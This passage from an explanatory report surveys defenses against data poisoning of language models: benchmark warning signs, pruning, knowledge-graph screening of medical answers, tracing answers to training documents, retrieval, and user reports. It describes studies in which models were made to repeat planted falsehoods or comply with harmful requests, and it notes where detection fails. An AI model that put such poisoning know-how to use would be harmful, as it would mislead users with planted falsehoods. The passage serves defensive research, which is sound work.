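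Hughes and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA scores could be a warning sign of poisoning. The poisoned models averaged within about 2.5% of matched clean models on four standard tests, but their TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 10%. This sign would be hard to use in practice, because the scores fell after some attacks and rose after others, and an auditor would need the matched clean model to see either change. In Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka's experiments with false facts, TruthfulQA scores barely changed.

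The researchers also tried to repair models by pruning, which deletes part of a network and, unlike activation patching, needs no clean copy. When they removed half of the attention heads or half of the layers of another type, compliance with harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score. Pruning worked less well against the negative tone. Removing half reduced the rate of negative answers from 46% to about 26%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 0.58 to about 0.44. Removing 90% left the models no better than chance on MMLU, yet 61–81% of their answers were negative.

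### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues' screen is the best-documented defense against the kind of planted falsehoods discussed here. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between named things. For example, a link labeled "treats" might connect the drug metformin to type 2 diabetes.

According to TechSpot, the program first picks out the medical terms in a model's answer, then compares the phrases that contain them with the graph. If a chatbot wrote that amoxicillin, an antibiotic, cures influenza, the program would recognize the drug and the disease, find no treatment link between them in the graph, and flag the claim. The check doesn't depend on how fluent the answer is or how often the model repeats it.

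In a simulation, the screen detected 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone. It needs only the text of the answer, so it works with any model and runs in nearly real time on consumer hardware.

The detection rate doesn't show how often the screen flags a correct answer, and NYU Langone gives no figure for that. False alarms can outnumber real detections when harmful answers are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the screen also flags 5% of the other 980. It would catch about 18 harmful answers and flag 49 sound ones, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. (The 2% and 5% are invented for this example.)

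The screen also depends on a complete and accurate reference graph. If the graph lacks a new treatment, the program may flag a true statement about it, and if the graph contains an error, a model that repeats the error will pass. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* recommends such graphs because they allow independent verification, but that advantage would disappear if someone built the graph automatically from the same web pages that caused the model's errors.

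Medicine suits this approach because many of its claims fit a simple form, such as a drug and the disease it treats. To check a claim about how many people Australian police arrested for arson, someone would first have to prepare a reference for that event. The screen also leaves the model unchanged, so the falsehood returns when someone uses the model without the screen.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

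A developer who learns that an answer is wrong may want to find the training texts that led to it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a system that searches the full training data of the open OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds passages of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

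A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues state explicitly. A model might have learned the same claim from other documents that word it differently. The search also requires the complete training data, which most developers keep secret. When the data is available, the underlying search engine can count how often a phrase occurs. A developer could get a rough local share by comparing the number of documents that name Berlin as the capital of France with the number that name Paris.

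Searches for exact wording work poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high each method ranked the true source. Such searches would probably also work poorly for tracing a false claim that many authors have expressed in their own words.

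Other methods examine the model's internal workings. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 100 of which contained the same error. In one version, the false examples gave silver's symbol as Na, which is sodium's, instead of Ag. In another, they replaced Canada with Korea. The models repeated the error in 78–87% of their answers to new questions.

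To find the source of a wrong answer, the method records the model's internal state at the end of the question and the direction in which that state would have to change to produce the answer. It does the same for every training example and ranks the examples by similarity. Among the 100 highest-ranked examples, 88–98% were false. With older methods, which compare how examples would change the model's weights, the figure was 11–53%. A random selection would give 10%.

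These results are impressive, but the task was easier than a real investigation. The 900 other examples were general instructions, so a method could do well by finding the examples about silver, without having to separate false statements about silver from true ones.

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) made the task harder by adding decoys. The researchers continued the pretraining of nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, along with rewritten versions. Some versions kept the topic and much of the wording but deleted or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. A tracing method had to rank the documents that supported an answer above these decoys. The researchers counted a success if a correct source was among the top ten.

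| Form of the question | Best existing search method | New ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Many words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The new ranking model did better because the researchers had trained it on answers with known sources, but it still found a source for fewer than one in five answers to indirect questions. This is a serious weakness for tracing false beliefs because they can appear in a briefing or a decision when nobody has asked about the fact directly. A real corpus also contains billions of documents instead of thousands, and it includes true statements that compete with the false ones.

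Tracing can help with repair only after someone has noticed a wrong answer. The developer must then remove the false texts and retrain the model from an earlier point, because the existing weights would still contain what it learned from them. Further training on true statements takes less computation, but in Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game it sometimes corrected the model's direct answers but made its decisions much worse.

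### Giving the model a trusted document

A chatbot with retrieval could consult a trusted document before it answers, which might make the falsehood in its weights matter less. The evidence on this is limited and mixed.

The attempted repairs failed in Alber and colleagues' medical experiments. TechSpot reports that neither different prompts nor further training on instructions worked against the poisoned data, and Hackaday reports that adding retrieval didn't solve the problem either. Neither article includes measurements of how much each remedy helped, so some may have helped partially.

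Tian and Rizoiu had more success when they put the correct facts in the prompt, both for capitals and for the bushfires. But they supplied exactly the facts the model needed. A retrieval system first has to find the right document among many, and the model then has to follow that document even when it contradicts its training.

The two results may therefore be compatible. Retrieval should work best for a narrow question with a clear answer in an official source. It should help less when the request doesn't mention the false claim, because nothing would prompt the system to look it up. For example, a request for a public briefing on the bushfires might not lead the system to search for the number of arson charges.

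Retrieval also depends on the quality of the documents. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of medical misinformation in clinical notes and social media, and one of the researchers warns that language models can still pass on false information. A hospital that connects a chatbot to its own records would have to consider that they may contain mistakes.

A good test would give a poisoned model and its matched control the same questions once with a trusted document, once with an irrelevant document and once with none. If the poisoned model still did worse than the control with the trusted document, researchers could check whether the system had found the right passage to learn whether the search or the model caused the errors.

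### User reports as a warning system

Users ask far more questions than any tester, and their complaints can reveal a topic that no test covered. The number of correct reports about a topic is roughly

questions × error rate × share of users who know the truth × share of those who report it.

Suppose users ask 100,000 questions about a topic each month, 2% of users know the right answer, and 1% of those who see an error report it. A poisoned topic with a 90% error rate would produce 18 reports a month, while an unpoisoned topic with a 5% error rate would produce one. A developer who sorts reports by topic could easily see the difference, especially if most of the reports quoted the same wrong answer.

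The signal disappears if few users know the truth. If one user in 1,000 is informed, the poisoned topic would produce about one report a month, the same as the sound topic with better-informed users. A microscopist might report "vegetative electron microscopy" as an error, but a student would more likely copy it into an essay. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that most people won't discover such errors without outside feedback.

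Some reports will also be mistaken, since high confidence was a poor guide to who was right in those experiments. Suppose that 10% of users believe a myth about a topic on which the chatbot is right 95% of the time. If 1% of those who receive the correct answer report it as an error, the developer gets 95 false reports a month, about five times as many reports as the poisoned topic produced in the first example. An organized group could submit more false reports deliberately.

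A cluster of reports is therefore a good reason to test a topic, but not enough to justify changing the model. The developer can ask several differently worded questions about the topic, with web search switched off, and compare the answers with a source that users and the model haven't influenced. This takes little work, because the reports narrow a thousand possible topics to a few.
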